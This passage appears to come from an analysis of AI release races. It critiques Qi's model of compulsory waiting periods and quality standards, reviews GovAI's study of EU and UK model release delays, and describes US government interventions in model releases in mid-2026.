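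Qi's own proof doesn't support this. Call the announcement date a, the length of the wait Δ and the discount rate r. The wait multiplies the value of leading by e^(−rΔ), because the leader's income arrives later. It multiplies the value of following by the same amount:

e^(−rΔ) × value of leading at a = e^(−rΔ) × value of following at a

The factor cancels, leaving the same condition that determined the release date without a waiting period. Qi notes this but then concludes that firms announce earlier by Δ. The condition instead implies that they announce on the date when they would otherwise have released, and release the model Δ later.

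In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market and, with no rule, releases at 0.38. A compulsory wait of 0.19 should have these effects on it:

| | No rule | With a wait, according to Qi | With a wait, from Qi's equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Release | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Quality | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

No firm would want to announce at 0.19, because it would earn about 0.12, compared with 0.21 if it let its rival go first.

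Qi also considers a rule that lets firms keep improving their models during the wait, and claims that it would delay the release and raise quality. This is also wrong for a short wait. When firms can keep improving a model, its value depends only on the day it comes out. They would announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38 as before, with no gain in quality. Qi seems to have attached the early announcement to the wrong version of the rule.

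Freezing the model keeps its quality at 0.32, whereas continued work would have raised it to 0.44 by time 0.57. The public therefore gets a worse model than it could have had then, but no worse than the one it would have had without the rule.

If only one of the two firms had to wait after announcing its model, the other could launch during that wait and still be first. The restricted firm could not win, so it would have no reason to hurry, and its rival could safely keep working until 2.40. Qi predicts that firms based in countries with waiting periods will announce earlier than others, but in this model they would announce later and lose the larger share of the market to a foreign competitor.

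The wait makes nobody safer in Qi's model because nobody learns anything from it. A real review could be more useful if testers examined the frozen AI model and officials were prepared to block its release.

### Would a minimum standard work better?

Qi prefers a rule that no firm may release a model below a certain quality. This can end the race completely. If the standard is so high that a firm that meets it would rather release at once than keep working, both firms develop their models until they pass and then release them at the same time.

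Qi calculates the total benefit to society as the value of the two models minus the harm they do, with later amounts counting for less. The figures in the paper assume that both firms release together even when there is no rule. The table corrects this by letting one lead and the other follow when that is what they would do:

| Rule | First release | Second release | Quality of each model | Benefit minus harm |
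|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.32 and 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Wait of 0.19 | 0.57 | 2.59 | 0.32 and 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Minimum quality of 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 2.54 | 0.54 and 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Both promise to wait until 2.40 and do so | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.91 and 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality of 0.93 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.93 and 0.93 | 0.71 |

The high standard is the best rule, as Qi says, and the tax achieves a little over half of the same improvement. But Qi also claims that any standard between the quality of a rushed model and the ideal is better than none. The third row contradicts this, because a standard that is too low can start a race. Without a rule, the second firm gives up on being first and spends a long time building a good model. With a minimum of 0.50, both firms have a decent chance at the market as soon as they reach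 it, so both release mediocre models at 0.69.

Regulators would have trouble deciding what to measure. A capable model can meet a quality standard and still be dangerous, so the standard would have to apply to the safeguards. Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting its own tests suggests that such a standard would be hard to write. Qi points out that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed their deadlines for the EU's AI Act. If nobody can say what counts as passing, a minimum standard delays releases for an unknown length of time. California avoided this problem with a law that requires frontier developers to disclose information but not to pass a test. That law replaced a 2024 bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have set safety requirements.

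China comes closer to a compulsory wait. Since August 2023, companies there have had to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Comparing Chinese models at filing and at release could show whether developers rush to file, but Qi doesn't do this. Buhai's proposed quiet periods would control only when companies publish results.

### Have European rules delayed models?

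The best evidence on how existing rules affect releases comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the developers delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

That makes 68 cases, counting the EU and the UK separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handle only text. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

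Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, far more than the average for all four companies. Customers in the UK never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, and those in the EU had to wait only once. Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late, though European developers could use it through the API from the first day.

GovAI thinks EU regulators caused more delays than UK regulators, despite broadly similar data protection laws, because they enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a government could reduce delays without weakening its rules by telling companies sooner what the rules mean. GovAI's explanation would also account for why delays became rarer over time. It found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026, though it suggests that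 companies had also become better at complying and keener to sell everywhere.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. It is too early to rule them out, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and regulators couldn't enforce them until a year later.

GovAI had to judge motives from public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may find it convenient to blame a regulator. A more important limit is that the study measures how far Europe lagged behind the US. If a developer postponed a launch everywhere to satisfy a European rule, the delay wouldn't appear. The 11% therefore shows how often Europeans had to wait longer than Americans, not how often regulation slowed a model's first release.

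### What happened in the US in June 2026?

GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now restrict European access to leading models more than European regulation does. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

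The government nevertheless intervened directly in two releases that summer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and the Mythos model it offered to selected organisations. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, before making it generally available on 9 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

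Anthropic lost 19 days of sales. If the narrow revenue window Dean Ball describes lasts three months, that is about a fifth of it. The order could work after the launch only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

These interventions avoided one of the problems in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Neither company had to trust the other to wait, because the same government was restraining both. But that government has much less power over developers abroad, so an American company could still worry that a Chinese one would use the delay to catch up.

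The government also gave developers little information to plan with. A company that knows which tests it must pass can start preparing months before launch, and if it knows a review will take 30 days, it can include that in its schedule. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore had to guess what officials would object to and how long they would take. That uncertainty is a reason to show officials a model early and to avoid promising customers a release date.
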